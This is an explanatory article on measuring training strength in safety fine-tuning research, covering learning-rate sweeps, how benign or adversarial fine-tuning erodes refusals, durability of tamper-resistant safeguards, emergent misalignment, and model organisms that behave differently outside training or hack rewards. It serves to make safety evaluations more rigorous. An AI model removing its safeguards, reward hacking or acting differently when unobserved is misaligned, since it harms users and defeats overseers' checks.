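# Learning-rate sweeps and dose-response reporting for safety fine-tuning claims

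## What a safety fine-tuning claim asserts, and why one setting is rarely enough

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a fairly small set of examples, usually to fit it to a task or a style of answering. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests before release, and many papers study how later fine-tuning affects this behaviour. Some report that it weakens refusal, or makes a model dishonest or broadly misaligned. Others report a safeguard that survives it. Many of these findings come from experiments that used one learning rate and one training length. A learning-rate sweep repeats the experiment at several learning rates and, in this report, several training lengths. Dose-response reporting plots the measured behaviour as a curve against the amount of training.

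### The terms of training

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Fine-tuning changes them through many small corrections. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the weights would have to move to change the error on those examples fastest) and updates the weights once. In the simplest version:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

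The learning rate scales how far each update moves the weights. Most of the work below uses the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the gradient according to its recent history, but the learning rate still multiplies the result. An epoch is one pass through the dataset, so the number of steps equals the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size. With 50,000 examples, one epoch takes about 390 steps at a batch size of 128 and about 3,120 at a batch size of 16.

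The learning rate can change during a run according to a schedule. Linear decay lowers it steadily, often to zero, while cosine decay lowers it along a smooth curve. A stated learning rate means little without the schedule. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which presents a method for preventing one kind of misalignment, used linear decay from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero in its short runs and a constant 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ in its long ones. These settings were chosen so that the first epoch would move the weights about equally far in both.

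A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through a run. A seed is the number that fixes a run's randomness, such as the order of the examples. Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights, whereas LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. The two methods usually call for different learning rates, so the same learning rate is not an equivalent treatment for both.

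The dose-response curve comes from toxicology. Researchers expose groups of organisms to increasing amounts of a substance and plot the response at each amount. Some curves stay flat up to a threshold, and others change direction because a substance that helps in small amounts can harm in large ones. A test at one dose shows the effect of that dose, but not where the threshold lies or whether half the amount would have been harmless. In fine-tuning, the dose is training strength, which depends on at least the learning rate and the number of steps, and different measures combine these differently.

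### One benign dataset at eight settings

In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small chat model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They used about 50,000 ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset, after removing 1,902 safety-related examples. Before and after training, they gave the model 330 harmful instructions, thirty from each of eleven categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the high-harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

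At the officially recommended settings (full fine-tuning for one epoch, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵, batch size 128), the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, or from 1 to 53 of 330 answers. An appendix gives the rate for seven more combinations of settings. The step counts in this table are calculated from the dataset size.

| Batch size | Steps in one epoch (approx.) | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
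|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 390 | 16.1% | 34.2% |
| 64 | 780 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 32 | 1,560 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 16 | 3,120 | 23.6% | 46.4% |

Every cell is far above 0.3%, so the effect has the same direction whichever cell is chosen. Its size depends on the cell, with values ranging from 15.8% to 46.4% for the same model and the same harmless data.

Within each row, the learning rate changes while batch size and the number of steps stay fixed, and a learning rate 2.5 times as high roughly doubles the harmfulness rate. The columns are harder to interpret because, at one epoch, a smaller batch also means more steps. Qi and colleagues suggest that higher learning rates and smaller batches produce larger and less stable updates, but the greater number of updates would explain the batch-size pattern equally well.

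More training steps alone do not seem to explain the differences in the column. In the paper's experiments with longer training, at the recommended learning rate and batch size of 128, Llama-2 reached 16.1% after one epoch, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five. The five-epoch run took about 1,950 steps, more than the batch-32 run in the table, which ended at 20.6%. The comparison is rough because the five-epoch run saw the same examples five times, and the paper reports no spread across seeds for these cells.

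For GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's fine-tuning service let users set only the number of epochs. The model's harmfulness rate was 5.5% before training and 31.8%, 27.3% and 23.0% after one, three and five epochs on Alpaca. A researcher who tried only five epochs would have reported an increase of 17.5 points, compared with 26.3 points after one epoch. Qi and colleagues think overfitting made the model's answers worse, including its answers to harmful requests. This is one of several reasons the rate can fall with more training.

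### Four claims and their logic

Papers draw four different conclusions from this kind of data, often in similar words. Here, *e*(η, T) is the change in refusal, honesty or misalignment after T steps at learning rate η, and R is the range of settings that the claim covers.

- An existence claim holds that fine-tuning can cause the effect: *e*(η, T) clearly exceeds noise for at least one setting in R.
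- A typicality claim holds that fine-tuning usually causes it: the same is true for most of R, with settings weighted by how often people use them.
- A durability claim holds that a safeguard or trained behaviour survives fine-tuning: *e*(η, T) stays below a stated tolerance at every setting in R.
- A comparative claim holds that one model or method suffers more than another: *e* for A exceeds *e* for B across R, or at settings that are fair to both.

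A single setting can establish only the existence claim, though it can also refute a durability claim, because one failure inside the stated range is a counterexample. One successful run is therefore enough to show that a safeguard can be broken, but a team proposing a safeguard has to search for runs that break it. Like a durability claim, a general null result ("fine-tuning on this data does not affect honesty") covers a range of settings, so one run that shows no effect does not establish it.

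### When one setting suffices

Even an existence claim requires a difference larger than the noise. Anyone who concludes from two scores that one recipe is worse than another assumes that a second run of either would give the same score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested that assumption on its own LoRA recipe by changing only the seed, which set the starting values of one added matrix and the order of the data. The variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error that papers usually quote.

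The best evidence on how much safety measurements vary between fine-tuning runs comes from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned two open models on two benign datasets, repeating runs with different seeds and saving a checkpoint after every epoch. In the worst case, a small Llama model trained for four epochs on the Dolly dataset fulfilled 0.73 or 0.82 of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. That nine-point gap is larger than many published differences between methods. It is too small to account for the effect itself, since fine-tuning on the original datasets substantially raised harmfulness for every pair of open model and dataset. However, every run used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Fraser and colleagues list the learning rate among the parameters that still need study, and observe that most researchers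 run such experiments only once, at one fixed setting, because of the cost.

The existence claim for benign data has held up since 2023. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models that had complied with none of a benchmark's harmful requests complied with more than 52% of them after full fine-tuning on only 100 Alpaca examples. Compliance stayed above 52% even when the researchers chose the examples with the least "gradient conflict", though in one condition this selection lowered it from 83.0% to 54.2%.

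### From "can" to "typically"

Researchers disagree more about how often ordinary users would encounter the effect. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, dispute the common belief that benign fine-tuning inevitably harms safety, and attribute the harm to poor training settings. They varied learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation (adding up the gradients of several batches before each update). For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the best settings cut the share of unsafe answers from 15.96% to 4.62% on Dolly and from 18.46% to 8.08% on Alpaca, while general helpfulness scores stayed roughly similar. On a third dataset, ORCA, the share was 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000.

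These results do weaken the case for "inevitably", but ORCA weakens it more than the tuning does. The tuned figures come from a search for good settings, so they too support only an existence claim, that fairly safe settings exist. Even 4.62% is above the 0% that Qi and colleagues measured for the same model on the same benchmark before any fine-tuning. Two other models, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3, still gave 13.27% and 18.27% at their best settings. The untuned baseline may also be unusual. After fine-tuning on Alpaca at the official settings, Qi and colleagues had found 5.2% on that benchmark, which is lower than the 8.08% that Kim and colleagues reached by tuning. The two teams may have used different prompts around the questions, but the gap shows that "fine-tuned on Alpaca" leaves much of the experiment unspecified.

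A typicality claim needs a population of settings, and a recommended recipe arguably supplies one. If most users copy the official settings, a run at those settings is good evidence about most users. It is weak evidence about those who depart from the recipe, for instance because their hardware cannot hold a batch of 128, and the recommended settings are near the mild end of the grid above. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also found that a higher learning rate raised harmfulness, up to a plateau. Provider safeguards may affect results too. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, its harmfulness score fell, and they suspect moderation behind the scenes.

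Research on emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data, has also had trouble separating what can happen from what typically happens. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. A few good examples appeared to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this quick recovery largely disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths of the responses. A sweep over learning rates and steps would not have caught this on its own, because the cause lay in the data.

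*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that different learning schedules made little difference to the outcome, and that misalignment mostly followed how well the model had fitted the training data. One schedule would probably have been enough in that setup, but showing this required testing several.

### What "resists" requires

Durability claims often include a number. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) describes safeguards that adversaries cannot remove "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". Giving a step count is better than giving no range, but it specifies only part of the dose. Two hundred steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ are a stronger treatment than two hundred at 2 × 10⁻⁵, and one benign epoch on Alpaca takes thousands of steps if the batch is small.

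Testing a defence at a single learning rate can hide its failures. *AsFT* (2025) proposes a defence that restricts the direction in which fine-tuning can move the weights, and compares it with two others, SafeInstr and BEA. Those two worked well within a narrow band of learning rates, but harmful scores rose rapidly outside it. A paper that tested either one only inside the band would have reported in good faith that it worked. AsFT was effective over a wider range, but that result comes from the paper proposing it, so an independent check would be welcome. Testing at only one training length can mislead in the same way. In *BLOCK-EM*, protection held for one epoch, but misalignment came back with further training.

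No finite set of runs proves that a safeguard holds at every setting, but researchers can search a stated range hard and report the worst result. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for tampering with model safeguards, uses 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack to search for the most harmful model that still keeps its general ability. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used case studies to show how easily durability evaluations go wrong and give a false sense of security. They advise researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threat models that they have examined rigorously.

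### Comparing models, datasets and methods

A comparison at one shared setting can favour whichever side that setting suits. The clearest demonstrations concern task performance. LoRA has many variants, each with reported gains over the original. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a variant named LoRA-GA scored 64.06 on a set of school mathematics problems and plain LoRA scored 52.82. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about a hundred times larger than plain LoRA's, so it can learn at a rate that is too low for plain LoRA. Such leads often vanished once the researchers swept the learning rate for every method. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a re-evaluation of ten LoRA methods, found much the same and blamed improper learning rates for "a false sense of LoRA advancements".

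Safety comparisons are open to the same error. In one adversarial test, a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same ten examples. After three epochs, Llama-2 looked far more fragile, with a harmfulness rate of 54.2% compared with 7.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. After ten epochs, the order had reversed, with Llama-2 at 68.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 87.3%. Either result alone would have supported a confident claim about which model is safer to open to fine-tuning.

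Comparing datasets raises a subtler problem because, as Fraser and colleagues point out, equal epochs on datasets of unequal size mean unequal numbers of steps. In the 2023 study, Llama-2 reached 16.1% on Alpaca and 12.1% on Dolly after one epoch at batch size 128. But Dolly has 14,624 examples, so its run took about 114 steps, compared with 390 for Alpaca. We can't separate the effect of the data's content from the effect of training length using those two figures alone.

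The ranking of LoRA and full fine-tuning can change with the training setup. On Alpaca, Qi and colleagues found 25.2% for LoRA and 16.1% for full fine-tuning, which makes LoRA look worse. But their LoRA run used a batch size of 16, and full fine-tuning at that batch size gave 23.6% at the lower learning rate and 46.4% at the higher. Kim and colleagues, who trained on Dolly, found the opposite order, with 3.72% for LoRA and 15.96% for ordinary full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning at its best settings gave 4.62%, which reduces LoRA's advantage to less than one percentage point.

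## Measuring training strength

To compare two fine-tuning runs, researchers need a scale for judging whether the runs are equally strong. They can use the settings they chose or the effects of training, much as toxicologists can record the amount of a substance an animal received or the concentration that reached its blood. The learning rate, the number of steps and the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) are like the amount received, since researchers choose them in advance and know them exactly. Training loss, the distance the weights moved and the change in the model's outputs are more like blood concentrations. They depend on the model and the data as well as the settings, and researchers learn them only once a run is under way.

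| Measure | What it records | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Number of weight updates | None |
| Tokens | Amount of text in the training batches | None |
| Learning rate × steps | Roughly the furthest that a single weight could have moved | None |
| Training loss | Error on the training examples | Almost none; a clean figure needs an extra pass over a fixed set of examples |
| Weight distance | Size of the difference between the current and the starting weights | A copy of both sets of weights and a subtraction |
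| Output divergence | Change in the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers | Running the starting model and every checkpoint on a set of prompts |

### Steps and tokens

A step count doesn't reflect the learning rate or the batch size. Token counts account for batch size and example length, and they are a natural unit for reporting how much compute a run used, but they leave out the learning rate and the number of updates. All eight runs in the 2023 grid by Qi and colleagues processed the same number of tokens, yet their harmfulness rates differed almost threefold.

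### Learning rate times steps

The obvious way to measure training strength is to multiply the learning rate by the number of steps. If the rate changes during the run, the measure is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. *BLOCK-EM* used this reasoning when it paired a decaying rate with a constant rate half as high.

The 2023 grid already shows a problem with the product, which can be larger in a run with a smaller effect. The run at 5 × 10⁻⁵ with a batch size of 128 had a product of about 0.02 and ended with a harmfulness rate of 34.2%. The run at 2 × 10⁻⁵ with a batch size of 16 had a product three times as large, about 0.06, but a rate of only 23.6%. The runs also differ in batch size, so this is not a clean test.

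The way Adam works explains part of the problem. (AdamW is Adam with a slight pull of all weights towards zero, which the following argument ignores.) For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, *m*, and a running average of their squares, *v*. It then makes this update:

change in weight = − learning rate × *m* / √*v*

Suppose the gradient for some weight is the same at every step. Then *m* equals the gradient, √*v* equals its absolute value, and their ratio is 1 or −1. The weight therefore moves by the learning rate η at each step, always in the same direction, regardless of the gradient's size. After T steps, it has moved ηT.

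Now suppose the gradient is pure noise with an average of zero. The moves mostly cancel, and the weight follows a random walk. After T steps, its typical distance from its starting point is roughly η√T. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, 100 steps move a weight by 0.01 if its gradients are consistent and by about 0.001 if they are noise.

Real gradients have both a steady and a random component. If a weight's gradient has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the steady part of its movement is about ηT · μ/√(μ² + σ²) and the random part is about η√T · σ/√(μ² + σ²). The two parts are equal when T = (σ/μ)², which is 100 steps if the noise is ten times as large as the mean. Most of the movement is random before that point and steady long after it. Because σ/μ differs between weights, some weights can be moving mostly at random while others in the same run are moving mostly steadily.

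If the gradients are consistent, a run at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ needs 1,000 steps to move a weight as far as a run at 10⁻⁴ moves it in 100. If the gradients are noise, it needs 10,000. In general, a learning rate N times lower needs between N and N² times as many steps. This estimate is idealised because it treats every weight separately and assumes that the mean and noise of the gradients stay fixed, although both change as the model learns. It also covers only how far the weights move, and two runs that move them the same distance can end with different weights and different behaviour.

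### A test on model organisms

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw in order to study it. Researchers can use one to test whether ordinary training removes a misbehaviour that appears only in situations the training never covers. In one set of such experiments, which compared high and low learning rates, the learning rate multiplied by the number of training steps was a very poor measure of training strength.

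In one setting, every prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. In the training data, the flag was always 0 and the answers always mentioned elephants. The original model already answered this way, so the training data never contradicted its existing behaviour. The researchers then gave the trained model prompts with the flag at 1. They counted mentioning cats, as instructed, as the unwanted behaviour, and counted that behaviour as removed if the model mentioned elephants anyway. The label "unwanted" is arbitrary, since the model is only following its instructions, but the setup mimics a model that behaves well in training and differently elsewhere.

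Seven other settings followed the same pattern. Most replaced the animals with a language, a level of formality, capital letters or an adult or childish style. The last concerned reward hacking, where a model exploits weaknesses in the tests for a coding problem instead of solving the problem. It used Qwen3-30B, a smaller model than the default, Qwen-235B. Qwen-235B was trained with LoRA at rank 8 (the rank sets the size of the added matrices), the Adam optimiser and a batch size of 32. GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini wrote most of the training answers. The learning rates ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³.

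The researchers had expected that dividing the learning rate by N would multiply the number of steps needed by about N or less. But when a high rate removed the unwanted behaviour in S steps, a rate N times lower, with N between 6 and 30, sometimes failed to do so in 6 × N × S steps, and in some settings even in 50 × N × S. Measured as learning rate times steps, the low-rate runs received 4 to 56 times as much training as had been enough at the high rate, yet the unwanted behaviour had not fallen to the 50% mark that defined success. These ratios are lower bounds, because the low-rate runs ended without reaching that mark and might never have reached it.

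A second comparison had the same result. For each setting, the researchers took a high-rate checkpoint that had lost less than 10% of its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and compared it with the low-rate run after proportionally more steps. The high rate removed substantially more of the unwanted behaviour in every setting.

Noisy gradients can account for some of this. For values of N from 6 to 30, 6N is at most N², so a low-rate run of 6N steps may not have moved its weights as far. This explanation does not cover runs of 50N steps, because 50N is larger than N² for every N below 50. On the idealised argument, those runs had enough steps to travel at least as far as the high-rate runs, even if all their movement was random. Either the learning rate affected where the weights went, or the idealisation leaves out something important about LoRA training.

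Random variation between runs weakens this conclusion a little. The researchers estimated this variation by repeating several settings ten times, changing only the order of the training examples. The number of steps needed to reach the 50% mark varied much more in some settings than in others. They used error bars of a factor of four, slightly wider than the spread in the most variable setting, and called them tentative. A ratio of 4 is at the edge of those bars, while a ratio of 56 is far outside them. If the true excess in a 50N case were four times smaller, 12.5N steps would still exceed N² for a tenfold difference in rate (125 against 100), but not for a thirtyfold one (375 against 900). The failure of simple proportionality is therefore well supported at the upper end, but the claim that no amount of noise could explain that failure is secure only for the smaller gaps in learning rate.

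The high rates also did more damage. In settings where Qwen-235B lost the unwanted behaviour at 5 × 10⁻⁴ or above, the researchers tested the first successful checkpoint on olympiad problems and two instruction-following benchmarks, IFEval and FollowBench. Many of these checkpoints had lost capability. A small amount of further training often restored most of it, for example training on 40 correct answers from the original model or a weaker trusted model. In the elephant setting, ten steps with four olympiad answers each were enough to help, and the unwanted behaviour mostly did not return. The researchers suspect that the high-rate training suppressed the lost skills shallowly instead of erasing them. The repair data included nothing that would have revived the unwanted behaviour, so it is unclear whether that behaviour was also only suppressed.

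These findings matter most for claims that a flaw is durable. If a team trains a model organism for 1,000 steps at a standard learning rate and reports that the flaw is robust because it survived, the test may have been far weaker than one would expect from the step count. The researchers recommend also trying learning rates about ten times the standard ones and checking the model's capabilities.

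### Training loss

Training loss is the model's average error on the training examples, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each correct token. Every training program records it, but it would have been a poor guide to how much the model had learned in the elephant setting. Obeying the flag and always mentioning elephants fit the training examples equally well, so the loss probably reflected little besides how closely the model had copied another model's style.

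In more ordinary fine-tuning, too, runs with the same loss are not necessarily equivalent. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about one billion parameters on the preferred answers in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. (Catastrophic overtraining is the finding that longer pretraining can make a model lose more of its abilities in later fine-tuning.) They trained each model at a range of learning rates, held constant after 20 warm-up steps, until it overfitted. At checkpoints during training, they compared the training loss with the average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of general ability.

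Loss alone is an insufficient measure of training strength, because at the same loss, models trained at higher learning rates had lost more general ability and their internal activations had drifted further. Rofin and colleagues measured the drift by finding the main directions in which the activations vary, before and after fine-tuning, and averaging the angles between the two sets of directions.

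To explain this, they followed the straight line between the weights before and after each update during the first 100 steps on one model, and recorded loss and drift along it. Drift grew about in proportion to the distance travelled, but the last part of a long step reduced loss by less than the first part. If, for illustration, a step of size *a* reduces loss by *a* − *a*²/2 and adds drift of *a*, then a step of 0.1 adds about 1.05 units of drift per unit of loss removed, and a step of 1 adds 2. A high-rate run that reaches a given loss in a few long steps therefore drifts further than a low-rate run that reaches it in many short ones.

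Rofin and colleagues argue that differences in the size of the weight changes can't trivially explain the gap, because runs with equal loss have made equal progress on the training objective. But equal loss does not imply equal distance in weight space, and the high-rate models may have forgotten more because their weights moved further. This matters little for choosing a measure, since loss doesn't show the extra damage in either case. The size of the effect also depends on the data. On a second dataset, Tülu 3, most of the forgetting happened at the start of training, and the scores then stayed roughly level while the loss continued to fall.

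By contrast, emergent misalignment did follow training loss in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. Its main schedule experiment trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice, using schedules that included cosine decay with and without restarts and three cyclic patterns. The researchers looked for pairs of runs in which the run that fitted the bad advice better was also better aligned. A large alignment gap within such a pair would have meant that the schedule could reduce misalignment for the same amount of learning.

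Most of the schedule's apparent effect was sampling noise. With only 24 test questions, scores differed by 16 or 17 points on a 100-point scale, but the largest gap was about 2 points with 320 questions about harmful behaviour and about 4 with 200 general questions. Loss was a good guide to misalignment on the harm-related questions, where its correlation with alignment score was 0.75 to 0.84. It was a looser guide on the general questions, where the correlation was 0.51, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variation. In some other combinations of model and data, loss fell quickly and then levelled off, after which it could no longer be used to distinguish a longer run from a shorter one.

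The two papers measured different outcomes, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether loss captures training strength. Giving bad advice outside finance extends what the model learned from the financial data, so it plausibly increases as the model fits those data. Accuracy on a science quiz depends on skills that the assistant conversations hardly exercised, so loss on those conversations is weak evidence of whether the model kept those skills. A high learning rate could reduce quiz accuracy without increasing bad advice outside finance.

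Rofin and colleagues changed the learning rate itself, while *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* mainly changed how it rose and fell during training. The plotted schedule runs in the latter used rates of 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, only a threefold range, and cyclic runs that shared a rate had very similar loss curves. An effect like the one in the model-organism experiments, where the rates differed by a factor of 6 to 30, could easily go unnoticed in that range. The results are therefore compatible, but neither shows whether emergent misalignment still follows loss when the learning rate varies by a factor of ten or more, which is the question safety researchers would most like settled. An experiment could settle it by training on the bad advice across such a range, matching the runs by loss, and testing both misalignment and general ability.

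### Distance in weight space

Weight distance is usually the square root of the summed squared differences between the current and the starting weights. With LoRA, researchers have to multiply the added matrices together before measuring the change, because different pairs of matrices can produce the same change in the model. The calculation needs no prompts or judge, and it detects weight changes that don't show up in the loss.

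Weight distance still weighs all directions equally, though some matter far more than others. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), a study of why some kinds of fine-tuning cause less forgetting than others, compared weight distance with other predictors of forgetting. Much of the comparison used a network small enough to train to completion hundreds of times. The network first learned to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise items of clothing, then continued training on the digits alone. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. The sweep covered 15 learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, two schedules, and one or two epochs. Including checkpoints, this gave about 500 models for each training method.

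The researchers fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting against each candidate measure and reported R², the share of the variation that the curve explains.

| Measure | R² for forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
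| Activation change, squared distance | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute differences | 0.34 |

The distance a model's weights moved was an unreliable guide to how much it forgot, since some models moved far and forgot little while others did the reverse. Scaling each weight's change by its importance to the old task helped, but left over 40% of the variation in forgetting unexplained.

Comparing models is harder still, because the same distance in weight space can mean a small change in one model and a large one in another. Rofin and colleagues added the same small amount of random noise to every weight of various pretraining checkpoints and measured how much the predictions changed. In all five model families they tested, predictions changed more in later checkpoints. In the two that kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, the sensitivity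 stayed flat until the rate began to fall and then rose steeply. The cause is uncertain, since a short follow-up run with SmolLM3 did not reproduce the rise. Random noise is only a stand-in for fine-tuning, which moves weights in particular directions, but these results are enough to rule out weight distance as a common scale for different models.

Weight distance can reveal a numerical fault that the product of learning rate and steps would hide. Many training programs store weights in bfloat16, which has only two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If the program keeps the weights only in this format, an update of 0.00001 leaves a weight of that size unchanged, and so do a thousand such updates in a row. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the apparent sparsity of some updates to this rounding. Training in a more precise format removed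 the sparsity but gave models with the same performance, so the rounding did no harm in their case. It could be more serious in a sweep, because it affects the lowest learning rates most and would make them look safer than they are.

### Divergence from the starting model

The best predictor in that table, KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), compares two probability distributions. For a prompt *x* and possible answers *y*, with π₀ the starting model and π the fine-tuned one:

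KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ over *y* of π₀(*y* | *x*) × log [π₀(*y* | *x*) / π(*y* | *x*)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the fine-tuned model gives less probability to answers that the starting model favoured. Suppose the starting model refuses a request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, and the fine-tuned model does each half the time. If these are the only two answers, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the models gives about 0.51, so a report has to state which model comes first. Shenfeld and colleagues use "forward" KL for the version that puts the starting model first.

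Forward KL is easier to measure across a sweep than reverse KL because it averages over the starting model's answers. Researchers can generate one set of answers and score it with every checkpoint, whereas reverse KL requires new answers from each checkpoint. Scoring takes much less compute than generating, but it still requires running a large model on every prompt for every point on the curve.

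Shenfeld and colleagues measured the KL divergence on prompts from the new task, yet it predicted forgetting on the old one. They mainly compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own good answers. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting at the same performance on the new task. When they plotted forgetting against KL divergence, models from both methods fell on a single curve. They then constructed training labels for the digits that kept the divergence as small as possible while still allowing perfect accuracy. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they chose the divergence in advance and forgetting changed as predicted.

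The relationship was weaker in a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, where the fitted curve had an R² of 0.71. The supervised runs covered mathematics, science and tool-use tasks, with learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ and batch sizes from 16 to 128. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. That may be right, but the learning rate would also produce scatter if it had an effect beyond its effect on KL. The researchers do not know whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

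There is a further gap for safety research, because the forgetting in these experiments was a loss of general capability, and a model can lose its refusals while keeping its capabilities. Averaging KL over tokens makes such a change easy to miss. If a model's first word decides whether it refuses, a divergence of 0.37 at that word adds less than 0.002 to the average over a 200-token answer. A slight change of style throughout the answer could add 0.05. Measuring KL on harmful prompts would detect the loss of refusals better, but KL would then include part of the outcome it is plotted against, so a close relationship between the two would prove little.

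### Using several measures together

None of these measures can replace reporting the learning rate and the number of steps separately. The safest main plot has steps on the horizontal axis and one curve for each learning rate, with the batch size and schedule stated. Someone repeating the experiment can set these values directly, which is impossible with a KL of 0.2 or a loss of 1.1.

The same runs can then be plotted against loss, weight distance or KL. If the curves for different learning rates come together when plotted against KL, as they largely did for forgetting in *RL's Razor*, KL captures what mattered about training strength for that behaviour. If they stay apart, as in the plots against loss by Rofin and colleagues, the learning rate had an effect that the measure missed. The test takes little extra work once the checkpoints exist, but it has to be repeated for each behaviour,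 because a measure that works for general ability may fail for refusal.

Matching runs on an observed measure can also hide a defence's effect. Suppose a defence protects refusals by keeping the model's outputs close to those of the starting model. It could look excellent at equal learning rate and steps, but at equal KL it may look no better than ordinary fine-tuning, because matching on KL removes the difference through which the defence works. A user who fine-tunes with a fixed recipe needs the comparison at equal settings, while a researcher who wants to know why the defence works can learn more from the comparison at equal KL.

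## Choosing the range from realistic deployment and attacker budgets

A sweep needs upper and lower limits for both the learning rate and the number of steps. Almost any safeguard survives a low enough learning rate and fails at a high enough one, if only because the model stops producing sensible text. Researchers could therefore get either result by moving the limits, so they should base them on something outside the experiment.

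The range should depend on whether a claim concerns accidental harm or deliberate misuse, because a safeguard can hold under the settings that ordinary developers use and still fail against an attacker. Those ordinary settings are the right range for claims about accidental harm. For claims about misuse, the range should cover what a specified attacker could do with the data, computing power and number of attempts available to them.

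### Defaults and limits of fine-tuning services

Many developers fine-tune through a hosted service, where they upload their examples and either accept the provider's default settings or enter their own. The defaults are a reasonable guide to what casual users run, although they don't show how many people change them. The table draws on Together AI's *Fine-tuning* documentation, Qwen Cloud's parameter reference, and AWS's *SFT*, a guide to supervised fine-tuning on Amazon's SageMaker platform.

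| Service | Default learning rate | Permitted learning rates | Default epochs | Permitted epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² | 1 | 1 to 20 |
| Qwen Cloud | 10⁻⁴ | Any above 0 | 3 | 1 to 200 |
| AWS | User must choose | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ | User must choose | 1 to 100 |

For LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B, IBM's *Parameters for tuning foundation models* gives a starting rate of 10⁻⁵, with five epochs and a batch size of 8. Suppose two developers train on the same 10,000 examples with default settings, one on Qwen Cloud and the other on IBM's service. The Qwen Cloud run, with a default batch size of 16, takes 1,875 steps at 10⁻⁴. The IBM run takes 6,250 steps at 10⁻⁵, or about 1,560 if the batch size applies separately to each of the four GPUs that IBM lists. The default learning rates differ by a factor of ten, so a sweep meant to represent both developers has to include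 at least those two rates.

The step counts are approximate because services process the data differently. Together AI uses packing by default, which joins several short examples into one long sequence. Together AI warns that this can make the effective batch size differ from the one the user set. A researcher reproducing such a run should take the number of steps from the training log instead of calculating it from the dataset.

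The permitted learning rates are a less useful guide. Oracle's *Hyperparameters for Fine-Tuning a Model in Generative AI* allows any rate between 0 and 1, and a rate near 1 would almost certainly wreck a language model. AWS sets a much lower maximum, but it applies the same limits to LoRA and full fine-tuning, which usually need different rates.

The AWS ceiling is also less strict for LoRA than it looks. LoRA multiplies its added matrices by a scaling factor, alpha divided by the rank, and AWS notes that the effective learning rate scales with this ratio. Users can choose an alpha from 16 to 256 and a rank from 8 to 128, so the ratio ranges from 0.125 to 32. Two LoRA runs with the same stated learning rate can therefore have very different effective learning rates. A sweep should hold the ratio fixed and report it.

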